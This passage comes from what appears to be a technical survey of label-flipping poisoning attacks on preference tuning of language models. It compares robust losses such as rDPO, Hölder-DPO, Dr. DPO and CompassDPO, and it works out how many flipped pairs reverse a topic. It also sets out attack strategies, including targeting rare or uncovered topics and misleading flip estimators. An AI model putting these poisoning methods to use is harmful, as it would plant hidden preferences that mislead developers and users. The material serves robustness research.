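The same derivation gives a shift of $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\beta v$ per flip, which at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ is 40% of the DPO shift. The distance between the effective flip share and one half shrinks by the same factor. The margin therefore cannot fall below $-0.85$ even if an attacker flips every label on a topic, but it also cannot rise above 0.85 on a clean topic. Smoothing shrinks the attack and the honest signal equally, so their ratio stays the same.

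A defender using rDPO against chosen flips also has to pick $\varepsilon$. If it is set to the overall flip rate in the medical example, 0.51%, the stretching factor is 1.01 and rDPO is practically the same as DPO. A much higher value would correct for random errors that may not exist and amplify the attacker's majority on the topic. Cross-validation is unlikely to help, since only about one pair in 200 in a held-out sample would be an attacked one.

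### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses tolerate random flips without knowing how many there are. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, proved this for losses that satisfy

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

for some constant $K$ at every margin. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-z)$, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the model comes to agree with the label. Here $K = 1$.

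The proof takes one line. Let $R$ be the average loss of some model on clean labels. A flip turns a loss of $\ell(z)$ into $K - \ell(z)$, so the expected loss on noisy labels is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon\,(K-R) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,R + \varepsilon K.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so the models have the same ranking with noisy labels as with clean ones, and the same model is best. Angluin and Laird's formula for the rate of disagreement with noisy labels is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends the theorem to $k$ classes, provided the flip rate is below $(k-1)/k$.

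Losses that meet the condition are harder to optimize. Gradient descent has little trouble minimizing a convex loss, because any local minimum is also a global one, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that none of the standard convex losses meets the condition. The condition requires $\ell(z) = K - \ell(-z)$. If $\ell$ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so $\ell$ must be both convex and concave, which makes it a straight line. A straight line is unbounded below unless it is flat, and a flat loss has no gradient to train the model with.

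The theorem still assumes the same flip rate for every pair. Suppose instead that pair $i$ flips with its own probability $\varepsilon_i$. The expected loss is then, up to a constant,

$$\frac1N\sum_i (1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\ell(z_i).$$

If every $\varepsilon_i$ is below one half, each pair still favors the correct label on average, though less strongly when $\varepsilon_i$ is higher. A model with zero loss on the clean data therefore still minimizes the expected loss on the noisy data. If the lowest achievable clean loss is $\rho > 0$, the 2017 paper bounds the clean loss of the model trained on noisy labels by $\rho/(1-2\varepsilon_{\max})$, where $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the highest flip probability of any pair.

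This bound is often too weak to use for preference data, because honest annotators disagree and $\rho$ is well above zero. With $\rho = 0.12$ and $\varepsilon_{\max} = 0.4$, the bound on the sigmoid loss is 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 achieved by a model that has learned nothing. No bound holds when an adversary chooses the flips. The adversary sets $\varepsilon_i = 1$ on the selected pairs, where the factor $1-2\varepsilon_i$ becomes $-1$, so training lowers the loss by making the model get those pairs wrong.

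Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced symmetric losses to preference tuning in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, calling their method SymPO. They let the flip rate depend on which of the two responses is really better. They argue that because a dataset lists the two responses in arbitrary order, one can swap the order at random, which averages the two flip rates into one. Their theorem requires both rates to be below one half, but one of their motivating examples is an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. This annotator mislabels every pair in which GPT-3.5's answer is better, so the flip rate on those pairs is 1 and the theorem does not cover them.

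They also prove that a model improves on its reference model if it learns a reward that ranks all responses correctly, even if the reward values are wrong. This result suits symmetric losses, which recover the ranking but not the values. The proof assumes that, for every pair, honest annotators choose the better response more than half the time. An attacker who flips most of the labels on a topic reverses the observed majority there, so the model learns the reversed ranking.

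### A majority vote on each topic

On a topic with its own parameter, the average sigmoid loss is

$$(1-q)\,\sigma(-z) + q\,\sigma(z) = (1-q) - (1-2q)\,\sigma(z).$$

If $q$ is below one half, the sigmoid loss keeps falling as $z$ rises, so the optimum is complete confidence in the correct answer. If $q$ is above one half, the optimum is complete confidence in the attacker's answer. The size of the majority among the topic's labels does not affect the optimum.

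*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for random flips in preference data. With the sigmoid loss and any flip rate below one half, the best model gives the preferred response a probability of 1 whenever annotators choose it more than half the time. With the DPO loss, by contrast, random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ change an honest preference probability $p$ to $p + (1-2p)\,\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 30%, a preference of 90% becomes 66%.

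Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant, but the result depends on whether the model must keep the same confidence or only the same ranking of answers. A drop from 90% to 66% changes the model's confidence but leaves the better answer ahead. On an isolated topic, DPO picks the right winner whenever most of the labels are right, as the sigmoid loss does. Ghosh and colleagues define noise tolerance by the share of right answers, and the counterexamples they cite against the logistic loss come from cases where a simple model has to fit all the data with the same few parameters.

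The loss that Liang and colleagues actually train with is a mixture,

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[\ell(z) + \alpha\,\sigma(-z)\big],$$

with $\alpha = 14$ in their main experiments. They keep some of the DPO loss because a pure majority vote turns every mild preference into certainty, which could erase the preferences of minorities. The tolerance theorem covers only the sigmoid part. Setting the derivative of the mixture to zero shows where it settles on an isolated topic. The table compares this with the other losses, using $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for rDPO and for label smoothing. Each entry is the best margin in favour of the correct answer, and an infinite entry means that the margin keeps growing for as long as training continues.

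| Local flip share | DPO | Label-smoothed DPO | rDPO | Sigmoid loss | ROPO's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +∞ | 0.85 | +∞ | +∞ | +∞ |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.32 | +∞ | +∞ | 3.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 1.10 | +∞ | 2.04 |
| 0.51 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −∞ | −0.32 |
| 0.6 | −0.41 | −0.16 | −1.10 | −∞ | −2.04 |
| 1 | −∞ | −0.85 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |

Every column changes sign at $q = 1/2$. The DPO optimum, $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, declines gradually, so an attacker who flips 40 of 100 pairs weakens the preference for the correct answer, and one who flips 51 barely reverses it. Under the sigmoid loss, 40 flips have no effect on the optimum and 51 reverse it completely. The sigmoid loss is therefore a better defence than DPO against an attacker who can reach less than half of a topic's pairs, but a worse one against an attacker who can reach slightly more.

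Real training runs would make the jump less abrupt, since they stop long before the margin becomes infinite. With a split of 49 to 51, the sigmoid loss also moves the model slowly. A pair's weight under this loss is $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, which is one quarter at the start of training and never higher, so the initial net push towards the attacker's answer is half as strong as under DPO.

In the ROPO experiments on random flips, Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a public set of dialogue comparisons and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model. On the original labels, the win rate was 90.6% with DPO and 89.2% with the mixed loss. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, it fell to 82.7% with DPO and 86.3% with the mixed loss.

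The full ROPO method adds a filter that discards the pairs with the highest loss, usually 20% of the data, partway through training. This brought the win rate at 40% flips to 88.1%. In another test with random flips, on summaries of forum posts, about 60% of the discarded pairs were mislabelled, compared with 34% when the filter used the DPO loss. The filter relies on wrong labels having higher loss than correct ones. On a topic where an attacker supplied most of the labels, the model learns to fit the attacker's labels, so the honest labels have the higher loss.

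### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

These failures may come from using a single $\varepsilon$ for every pair. Given the 51% error rate among the 100 medical labels, a method could correct for that local rate and recover the right answer. FA-DPO, the correction by Xu and colleagues, is designed to learn such local rates. It estimates a flip probability $\hat\varepsilon$ for each pair, inserts it into their formula for the probability of the observed label, and trains the model to make the observed labels as likely as possible. A pair with $\hat\varepsilon = 0.5$ has no influence on training, and when $\hat\varepsilon$ is above 0.5 the loss pushes the model away from the label. Neither rDPO nor the symmetric losses can reverse a label in this way.

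A logistic regression produces the estimate from six numbers. These are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards under the current model. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

In their main tests, Xu and colleagues generated flips from features of this kind, so the errors were concentrated in particular kinds of pairs. To make the task harder, they let the estimator see only the lengths. With 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset flipped this way, a one-billion-parameter model picked the better response in 70.8% of test pairs after FA-DPO, 51.9% after DPO and 47.7% after rDPO, which is slightly worse than guessing. A correction that amplifies wrong majorities could well explain the rDPO result, although rDPO beat DPO in the same test at flip rates up to 30%.

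These results show that a method can undo even heavily concentrated flips if they follow a pattern that its features capture. An adversary will avoid such patterns. If the attacked medical pairs are about as long and as probable as other pairs, the regression cannot single them out. It assigns them roughly the dataset's average flip rate, and at a rate of 0.51%, FA-DPO is almost the same as DPO.

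All six numbers also stay the same when the two responses trade places. The regression therefore receives identical inputs for a pair before and after a flip, and it can only learn that a certain kind of pair is unreliable. Suppose all 100 medical pairs share one estimate $\hat\varepsilon$. Minimizing the FA-DPO loss then leads the model to give the attacker's answer a probability of

$$\frac{q-\hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon},$$

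as long as this lies between 0 and 1. This is the rDPO formula again, with a local estimate in place of the global rate, so the result is only as good as the estimate.

FA-DPO also cannot resolve the ambiguity of a 49-to-51 split. The labels alone do not determine whether $\hat\varepsilon$ should be 0.51 or 0.49, and an estimate of 0 with a nearly undecided model fits them equally well. The paper's two convergence results do not resolve the ambiguity, because each assumes what the other proves. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model reaches the clean optimum if the flip estimates are accurate, and that the flip estimates converge if the language model already matches the true preferences.

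Knowledge the model has gained from other pairs can break the tie. Xu and colleagues use this knowledge by adding a warm-up phase in which the regression learns from the language model's early judgments, before the model has had time to memorize wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped in a dialogue dataset and one particular training schedule, the warm-up raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%. This should help against an attacker whose target contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, and much less where that pattern already supports the attacker's answer.

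The estimate also gives an attacker a new target. Suppose someone flips most of the long pairs on programming, a subject where the model already knows the better answers. The regression may then assign a high flip probability to long pairs in general, including $\hat\varepsilon = 0.7$ to long medical pairs that nobody has altered. At the start of training, FA-DPO would give each of those medical labels a weight of $-0.2$, where DPO would give it 0.5, and the model would begin to learn the opposite of what the annotators chose. Xu and colleagues did not test this attack, so it is unclear how many flips it would take.

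## Losses that give less weight to suspicious pairs

FA-DPO uses several features of a pair to estimate how likely its label is to be wrong, while other methods rely mainly on the margin. If a model fits most of a dataset but still gives one label a very low probability, that label may be a mistake, so the loss can give the pair less weight, whereas DPO gives it more. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with contaminated data, has a standard way to measure how much such a pair affects the fitted model.

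### The influence of one bad pair

Take a clean dataset, replace a small share $t$ of it with copies of one bad pair, and train to convergence. The influence function is the rate at which the trained parameters $\theta(t)$ start to move as $t$ rises from zero:

$$\mathrm{IF} = \frac{d\theta(t)}{dt}\bigg|_{t=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell.$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the bad pair's gradient at the clean optimum. The matrix $H$ is the average second derivative of the loss on the clean data, and it measures how strongly those data constrain the parameters. In the log-linear model the influence is $\beta\,w(z)\,H^{-1}v$, where $w(z) = -\ell'(z)$ is the rate at which the pair's loss falls as its margin grows.

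Influence is bounded if it stays below a fixed limit however strongly the model disagrees with the label. It is redescending if it falls to zero as $z$ goes to minus infinity, so that a sufficiently implausible label has almost no effect. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduced the redescending property to preference tuning and compared existing losses by whether they have it.

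Under DPO the pull is $\sigma(-z)$, which rises to 1, so its influence is bounded but not redescending. IPO, a variant of DPO from 2023, uses a squared loss instead:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}}(z) = \left(\frac{z}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Its pull is proportional to $\tfrac12 - z$, so it grows without bound as the disagreement grows. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that the influence is infinite in the limit.

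IPO's squared loss has unbounded influence, but it also keeps margins small. On an isolated topic with local flip share $q$, the optimal IPO margin is $\tfrac12(1-2q)$. If an attacker flips every label on the topic, the margin falls only to $-0.5$, whereas under DPO it would keep falling towards minus infinity. A pair's pull becomes very large only when other pairs with overlapping features have already driven its margin far from zero. In a test with 30% random flips on Anthropic's dialogue data, IPO picked the better response in 61.5% of test pairs and DPO in 58.5%, even though only DPO has bounded influence. The limit at infinite disagreement is therefore a poor predictor of how a loss performs on ordinary data.

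### Dr. DPO

The test with IPO comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, whose own method is Dr. DPO. It replaces the average loss with

$$L = -\beta' \log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \exp\frac{\log\sigma(z_i)}{\beta'}\right) = -\beta' \log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(z_i)^{1/\beta'}\right),$$

where the temperature $\beta' > 0$ is separate from DPO's $\beta$. Since the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, the chain rule gives

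$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac1N\,\omega_i\,\sigma(-z_i), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\sigma(z_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac1N\sum_j \sigma(z_j)^{1/\beta'}}.$$

The loss multiplies each pair's DPO weight by a factor $\omega_i$, which is small when the label is unlikely under the model. The factors average 1 over the dataset. A high temperature makes them nearly equal, so the loss approaches DPO, while a low temperature concentrates the weight on pairs whose labels are most likely under the model.

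Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two pairs, an intact one with a loss of 0.1 and a flipped one with a loss of 1.0. At a temperature of 0.1, the factors are about 2 for the intact pair and 0 for the flipped one, so the flipped pair gets almost no weight. But at the default temperature of 1, the factors are 1.42 and 0.58. After these are multiplied by the DPO weights, the flipped pair still gets 2.7 times as much weight as the intact one, compared with 6.6 times under DPO.

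At the default temperature the loss has a simple form. It becomes

$$L = -\log\left(\frac1N\sum_i \sigma(z_i)\right).$$

The logarithm is increasing, so a model minimizes this loss exactly when it maximizes the mean of $\sigma(z)$. The sigmoid loss is the mean of $\sigma(-z)$, which equals 1 minus the mean of $\sigma(z)$. Dr. DPO computed over the full dataset therefore has the same minimizers as the sigmoid loss, and the two gradients differ only in length. Like the sigmoid loss, it tolerates random flips and follows the majority vote on an isolated topic.

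The equivalence is weaker when training averages over small batches, because each batch then has its own denominator. With a single pair per batch, the factor is always 1 and Dr. DPO is the same as DPO. Temperatures above 1 also weaken the vote. The best margin on an isolated topic is then $\frac{\beta'}{\beta'-1}\log\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is twice the DPO margin at a temperature of 2.

The method takes its name from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model on the least favourable reweighting of the data within some distance of the original, and so gives more weight to pairs with high loss. Wu and colleagues also refer to a worst case, but their formula selects the reweighting with the highest log-likelihood, which is the most favourable one. Their theory therefore applies to datasets whose implausible labels are wrong, and an adversary can build a dataset where this is not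 true.

Dr. DPO did well when labels were flipped at random. On the dialogue data, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. DPO reached 58.8% accuracy when 40% of the labels were flipped, compared with 57.1% for rDPO and 55.2% for DPO. GPT-4 preferred its answers to those in the dataset 61.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for DPO. But Dr. DPO's win rate was only 56.7% when no labels were flipped, so the win rates are probably quite noisy.

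Fujisawa and colleagues classify Dr. DPO as bounded but not redescending, which conflicts with the formula for $\omega_i$. If one pair's margin goes to minus infinity while the others stay fixed, its contribution to the gradient is proportional to $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}\sigma(-z)$ and falls to zero. Their proof starts from the gradient that Wu and colleagues give, where the denominator is a mean over all pairs, but the influence function they derive from it uses a mean over the flipped pairs only. If all the flipped pairs are alike, the numerator and denominator shrink together, $\omega$ stays at 1, and the influence function has the same limit as for DPO. But an influence function describes vanishingly small contamination, for which the mean over all pairs is the mean over the clean ones, and that doesn't shrink. By the standard definition, Dr. DPO is therefore redescending at every finite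 temperature. The other classification would be right for a batch of only flipped pairs.

### Hölder-DPO

Hölder-DPO is the method that Fujisawa and colleagues designed to be redescending. They start from the fact that DPO minimizes the KL divergence between the labels and the model's predictions. This divergence contains a logarithm, which heavily penalizes a model for giving any observed label a low probability. They replace it with the Hölder divergence, which for $\gamma > 0$ is

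$$D_H(p\,\|\,q) = S_\gamma(p\,\|\,q) - S_\gamma(p\,\|\,p), \qquad S_\gamma(p\,\|\,q) = \phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[q^\gamma]}{\mathbb{E}_q[q^\gamma]}\right)\mathbb{E}_q[q^\gamma].$$

In this formula $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ (here only) is the model's. The function $\phi$ can be any continuous function with $\phi(1) = -1$ and $\phi(h) \ge -h^{1+\gamma}$. They choose $\phi(h) = \gamma - (1+\gamma)h$, because it also lets them estimate what share of the labels is wrong. With $\sigma(z)$ as the model's probability for a label, the loss on one pair becomes

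$$\ell_H(z) = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(z)^\gamma + \gamma\,\sigma(z)^{1+\gamma}.$$

Their main theorem is that the influence of flipped pairs is proportional to the average of $\sigma(z)^\gamma\,\nabla\ell$ over those pairs, where $\nabla\ell$ is the DPO gradient. As the disagreement grows, $\sigma(z)^\gamma$ falls to zero and the DPO gradient stays bounded, so their product also goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded.

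Differentiating the loss they train with gives a slightly different pull,

$$w_H(z) = \gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(z)^\gamma\,\sigma(-z)^2,$$

with one more factor of $\sigma(-z)$ than the theorem has. In the exact divergence, the expectation under the model does not depend on the data. It is too hard to compute, so they replace it with an average over the training pairs, an approximation they list among the method's limitations. The extra factor tends to 1 when the model strongly disagrees, so the pull still redescends.

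At the default $\gamma = 2$, the pull is $6\,[\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)]^2$, which is the same at $z$ and $-z$. The losses at these two margins always sum to the same value, $\ell_H(z) + \ell_H(-z) = -1$. Default Hölder-DPO is therefore a symmetric loss, and the theorem of Ghosh and colleagues guarantees that it tolerates uniform random flips, without requiring influence functions. On an isolated topic, it follows the majority of the labels, as Dr. DPO does at its default temperature.

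The table compares the pulls, rescaled so that each equals 0.5 at a margin of zero. A negative value means training pushes the margin back down.

| Margin | DPO | IPO | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | Hölder-DPO, $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | −3.5 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −1.5 | 0.210 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 2.5 | 0.210 | 0.088 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 4.5 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

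At $\gamma = 1$ the loss is $[1-\sigma(z)]^2 - 1$, the squared error of the predicted probability minus a constant. Its gradient also falls back toward zero when the model strongly disagrees with a label. But on an isolated topic its optimum is $\sigma(z) = 1-q$, as under DPO, so a loss can give almost no weight to extreme outliers while each flipped label on a less extreme pair still lowers the model's confidence. In the film-review task that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had used, with 40% of labels flipped at random, the mean sentiment score was 0.90 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.94 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.96 at $\gamma = 6$.

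### Finding the mislabelled pairs

Hölder-DPO can also pick out labels that are probably wrong. After training, it estimates the share of correct labels as

$$\hat\xi = \left(\frac1N\sum_i\sigma(z_i)\right)\frac{\sum_i\sigma(z_i)^\gamma}{\sum_i\sigma(z_i)^{1+\gamma}}$$

and flags the fraction $1-\hat\xi$ of pairs with the lowest $\sigma(z)$. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every wrong one a probability of 0, the second factor is 1 and the estimate is exact.

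On 10,000 film-review pairs, the estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. With 40% of labels flipped, the default setting estimated 23.7%. About 93% of the pairs it flagged were flipped, so it found roughly 55% of all flips. Setting $\gamma = 6$ raised the estimate to 41.2% and found about 86% of the flips, but precision fell to 83%. On a second dataset, with 42,500 dialogue pairs, both the estimated rate and the flagged pairs were nearly perfect.

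In these tests Fujisawa and colleagues flipped labels at random, and the datasets made wrong labels easy to recognize. A sentiment classifier had ranked the film reviews, and the researchers dropped pairs with nearly equal scores. In the dialogue data GPT-4 had written the preferred answers, so a difference in writing style may have been enough to predict the correct label. Their theory similarly assumes that flipped labels have a negligible probability under the true model. That assumption is doubtful for close comparisons. If honest annotators choose the better response 62% of the time, a flipped label has a probability of 38% under the true model.

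Fujisawa and colleagues also ran Hölder-DPO on Anthropic's original dialogue data, whose true error rate is unknown. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, and every method they tried improved after they removed the flagged pairs. DPO trained on the filtered data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. But the examples they print are ambiguous. One user asks how to take cocaine and another asks where to hide a camera among someone's belongings, and in both cases the annotators preferred the less informative answer. The researchers count these labels as flips because the rejected answer was more helpful, but an annotator who wanted the model to give less help with such requests would have chosen the same labels on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats the majority's view as the truth and minority views as noise.

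The detector can fail on the dataset of 10,000 pairs with 100 on one medical question. Suppose an attacker flips 51 of the 100 and training fits every majority with full confidence. The model then gives the attacker's 51 labels a probability of 1 and the 49 intact labels a probability of 0. The estimate is $\hat\xi = 9951/10000$, so the reported flip rate is 0.49%, close to the true 0.51%. But the detector flags the 49 intact pairs, and removing them would leave only the attacker's labels on the topic.

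### Estimated reliability and capped losses

Some methods combine the margin with other information. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability $\eta_k$ for each annotator $k$, the probability that a label from that annotator is correct. Applied to DPO, their method computes the probability that a particular label is correct from Bayes' rule,

$$c = \frac{\eta_k\,\sigma(z)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(z) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-z)} = \sigma\!\left(z + \log\frac{\eta_k}{1-\eta_k}\right),$$

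and trains on the label with weight $c$ and on its opposite with weight $1-c$. It then resets each annotator's reliability to the average $c$ of their labels, and the two steps alternate throughout training.

The pull on the margin is $c\,\sigma(-z) - (1-c)\,\sigma(z) = c - \sigma(z)$. For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, it is 0.40 at $z = 0$, 0.43 at $z = -2$ and 0.12 at $z = -4$, so it redescends, though at a more negative margin than under Dr. DPO. Cao and colleagues describe training on a noisy label as eventually turning towards the opposite preference. When $c$ is recomputed at every step, as in their algorithm, the pull reverses only for an annotator whose estimated reliability is below one half, because $c$ is smaller than $\sigma(z)$ only in that case.

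RE-PO can do better than a majority vote on each topic, because an annotator's labels on other topics affect how much their labels on a given topic count. Suppose each annotator labelled 200 pairs and one person made all 51 flips on the medical question. That person's reliability is at most 0.745, so each flip has a pull of at most about 0.245 at a margin of zero. If the other annotators have a reliability of 0.99, their 49 labels have a pull of 0.49 each and outweigh the 51 flips by almost two to one. This protection disappears if the attacker edits the finished dataset and spreads the flips over 51 annotators, because each annotator's reliability then falls by only half a percentage point.

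The method also depends on good estimates of how reliable the labels are. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers the true reliabilities if the language model already matches the true preferences and each update uses the whole data distribution. In practice, the model learns from the same labels whose reliability it has to judge. In their tests, the method raised scores by up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares chatbot answers, but a better average is little evidence of how the model does on one targeted topic.

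A different approach limits the losses themselves. To winsorize a set of numbers is to replace the extreme values with a cutoff. CompassDPO, which in an earlier version was called wDPO, applies a softer form of this to each training batch. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, set the cutoff $\tau$ at a chosen quantile of the batch's losses and replace each loss above it with

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell + \lambda\tau, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

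The loss multiplies a suspicious pair's gradient by $1-\lambda$, so the pair keeps some influence unless $\lambda$ reaches 1. This is useful because a pair with a high loss may be hard but correctly labelled.

Before capping, CompassDPO also mixes in the loss for the opposite label on a few pairs. It ranks pairs by how much the loss would fall if their labels were swapped. A swap adds the margin $z$ to the DPO loss, so the loss would fall by $-z$, and the method selects the pairs with the most negative margins in the batch. A budget limits the total amount of mixing, and the method does no mixing during the first 30% of training, while the margins are still unreliable.

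CompassDPO was motivated by a diagnostic run in which DPO trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for three epochs. A small part of each batch came to supply most of the gradient, while accuracy on held-out pairs stalled or fell. On a public safety dataset with its original labels, CompassDPO won 84.0% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B, against 82.5% for Dr. DPO, 82.1% for rDPO and 69.2% for DPO. These gains are hard to attribute to noise tolerance alone, because label-smoothed DPO, which is also meant for noisy labels, won only 59.5%. Smoothing limits how confident the model can become, while rDPO and default Dr. DPO push it towards more confidence than DPO does. Greater confidence may itself have helped on this dataset.

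### What the influence function leaves out

The influence function is a derivative at zero contamination, so it describes the effect of the first few bad pairs and may badly mispredict the effect of many that agree with each other. One example is an isolated topic under the sigmoid loss, with a small penalty of $0.0005\,z^2$ on the margin $z$ to keep the optimum finite. The best margin with clean labels is 5.24, and the influence function there predicts that the margin falls by 1.69 times the share of labels that are flipped.

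| Local flip share | Predicted margin | Actual best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.24 | 5.24 |
| 0.4 | 4.56 | 3.90 |
| 0.51 | 4.38 | −2.04 |

The predicted margin is tolerable when 40% of the pairs are flipped but has the wrong sign at 51%. An attacker who flips 51 of the 100 pairs on a topic changes only a small fraction of the whole dataset, but just over half of the pairs that determine this margin.

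Fujisawa and colleagues argue that the Hölder loss can be robust to heavy contamination. If the true model gives every flipped label a negligible probability, those labels add almost nothing to the loss near the true parameters, however many there are. But this argument only describes the loss near those parameters, and training starts elsewhere. A model that has learned the attacker's answer gives the intact labels on the topic a negligible probability, so near that model's parameters the intact labels add almost nothing to the loss either.

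The influence function also contains the feature difference $v$ and the matrix $H^{-1}$, and a redescending loss controls neither. Regression has the same problem: an observation with extreme predictor values, called a leverage point, can tilt the fitted line even if the fitting method limits the effect of large errors. For preference pairs, a large $v$ usually comes with a large margin, so a redescending loss gives the pair less weight. The exceptions are pairs whose $v$ lies in a direction in which the model has not yet formed a preference. For example, let $\beta = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\theta = (2, 0)$. Under the sigmoid loss, a flipped pair with $v = (-1, 0)$ has a margin of $-2$ and a gradient of length 0.105. A flipped pair with $v = (0, 2)$ has a margin of zero and a gradient of length 0.5, nearly five times as long.

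Rare features make this worse because of $H^{-1}$. If only 1% of pairs have a given feature, the clean data constrain its parameter about a hundredth as strongly as they would if every pair had it, so the same gradient moves the parameter about a hundred times as far. The proof that Hölder-DPO redescends assumes bounded gradients and a positive definite $H$. These assumptions rule out infinite leverage, but an attacker can still gain a lot of leverage by picking pairs on a rare topic.

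### When the flipped pairs have the low loss

The premise that a bad label has a high loss holds if the model learns the right answer first. Take an intact pair at $z = 2$ and a flipped pair on the same topic at $z = -2$. At temperature 1, Dr. DPO multiplies their DPO weights by factors in the ratio $\sigma(2)$ to $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.88 to 0.12, so the flipped pair loses most of its weight. If the model has instead learned the attacker's answer, so that the flipped pair is at $z = 2$ and the intact one at $z = -2$, the ratio is reversed, with 0.88 for the flipped pair and 0.12 for the intact one.

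In this second case, DPO would give the intact pair 7.4 times the pull of the flipped one, which is how it corrects a model that has learned something wrong. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO, at their default settings, make the two pulls equal. CompassDPO may even train the intact pairs towards the opposite label, because they now have the most negative margins.

Stronger downweighting makes the outcome depend on what the model believes at the start. Under the Hölder loss on an isolated topic, the margin for the correct answer rises whenever

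$$(1-q)\,\sigma(z)^\gamma\sigma(-z)^2 > q\,\sigma(-z)^\gamma\sigma(z)^2.$$

Dividing and taking logarithms gives $(\gamma-2)\,z > \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. From a starting margin $z_0$, training therefore moves towards the correct answer if $q < \sigma\big((\gamma-2)\,z_0\big)$ and towards the attacker's if $q$ is larger. For $\gamma$ of 2 or more, it then keeps going in that direction. The number of flips an attacker needs among 100 pairs follows from this:

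| Starting margin for the correct answer | $\gamma=2$ | $\gamma=4$ | $\gamma=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 89 | 99 |
| 0 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| −1 | 51 | 12 | 2 |

A high $\gamma$ makes the topic very hard to attack if the rest of the data has already made the model favour the correct answer. But if it has made the model favour the wrong answer, two flips are enough at $\gamma = 6$, the setting that gave the best result in the test with 40% random flips. Dr. DPO at temperatures below 1 behaves the same way, with $1/\beta'-1$ in place of $\gamma-2$. Wu and colleagues found that lower temperatures work better as the rate of random flips rises, so a defender who expects a lot of noise would tend to choose the settings that depend most on the starting margin.

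The protection in the top row of the table would apply to many attacks. In the earlier model with one shared parameter and one for the topic, training at first moves towards the correct medical answer even if an attacker has flipped all 100 labels, so the flipped pairs soon have negative margins. At a margin of $-4$, a flipped pair has a pull of 0.982 under DPO and 0.018 under the sigmoid loss. The model therefore learns the attacker's exception far more slowly under the sigmoid loss, and training may well end before the model has learned it. The same applies to a backdoor that trains behaviour the rest of the data discourages. Downweighting helps for the same reason when clean pairs outnumber flipped ones on the same behaviour.

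An attacker can avoid the problem by targeting a question that the rest of the data doesn't cover, such as which of two similar products to recommend. If the attacker flips every pair that compares the two products, no intact pair contradicts the new labels, and nothing the model learns from other pairs pushes the flipped pairs' margins below zero. The flipped pairs start at $z = 0$ like all the others, and their loss falls as the model learns them. By the end of training, a method that ranks pairs by loss places them among the most trustworthy in the dataset.

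## How many chosen pairs are enough

The number of pairs an attacker must corrupt depends mainly on how much of the model's behaviour they want to change. In the running example, with 100 medical pairs among 10,000, 51 flips can reverse the answer to one question, but reversing the model's preferences on every subject would take thousands. Published attacks corrupt between 0.3% and 30% of the pairs, and much of that variation arises because some attacks have narrower aims than others.

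### Steering the whole policy

Suppose the attacker has a target policy in mind, with parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Training settles where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean DPO loss at the target, summed over all pairs. Unless the target is already the clean optimum, $g^\dagger$ is not zero, and training on clean labels moves the model away from the target. In the log-linear model each flip adds a fixed vector $\beta v_i$ to the gradient, so a set $A$ of flips makes the target the end point of training exactly when

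$$\sum_{i\in A}\beta v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

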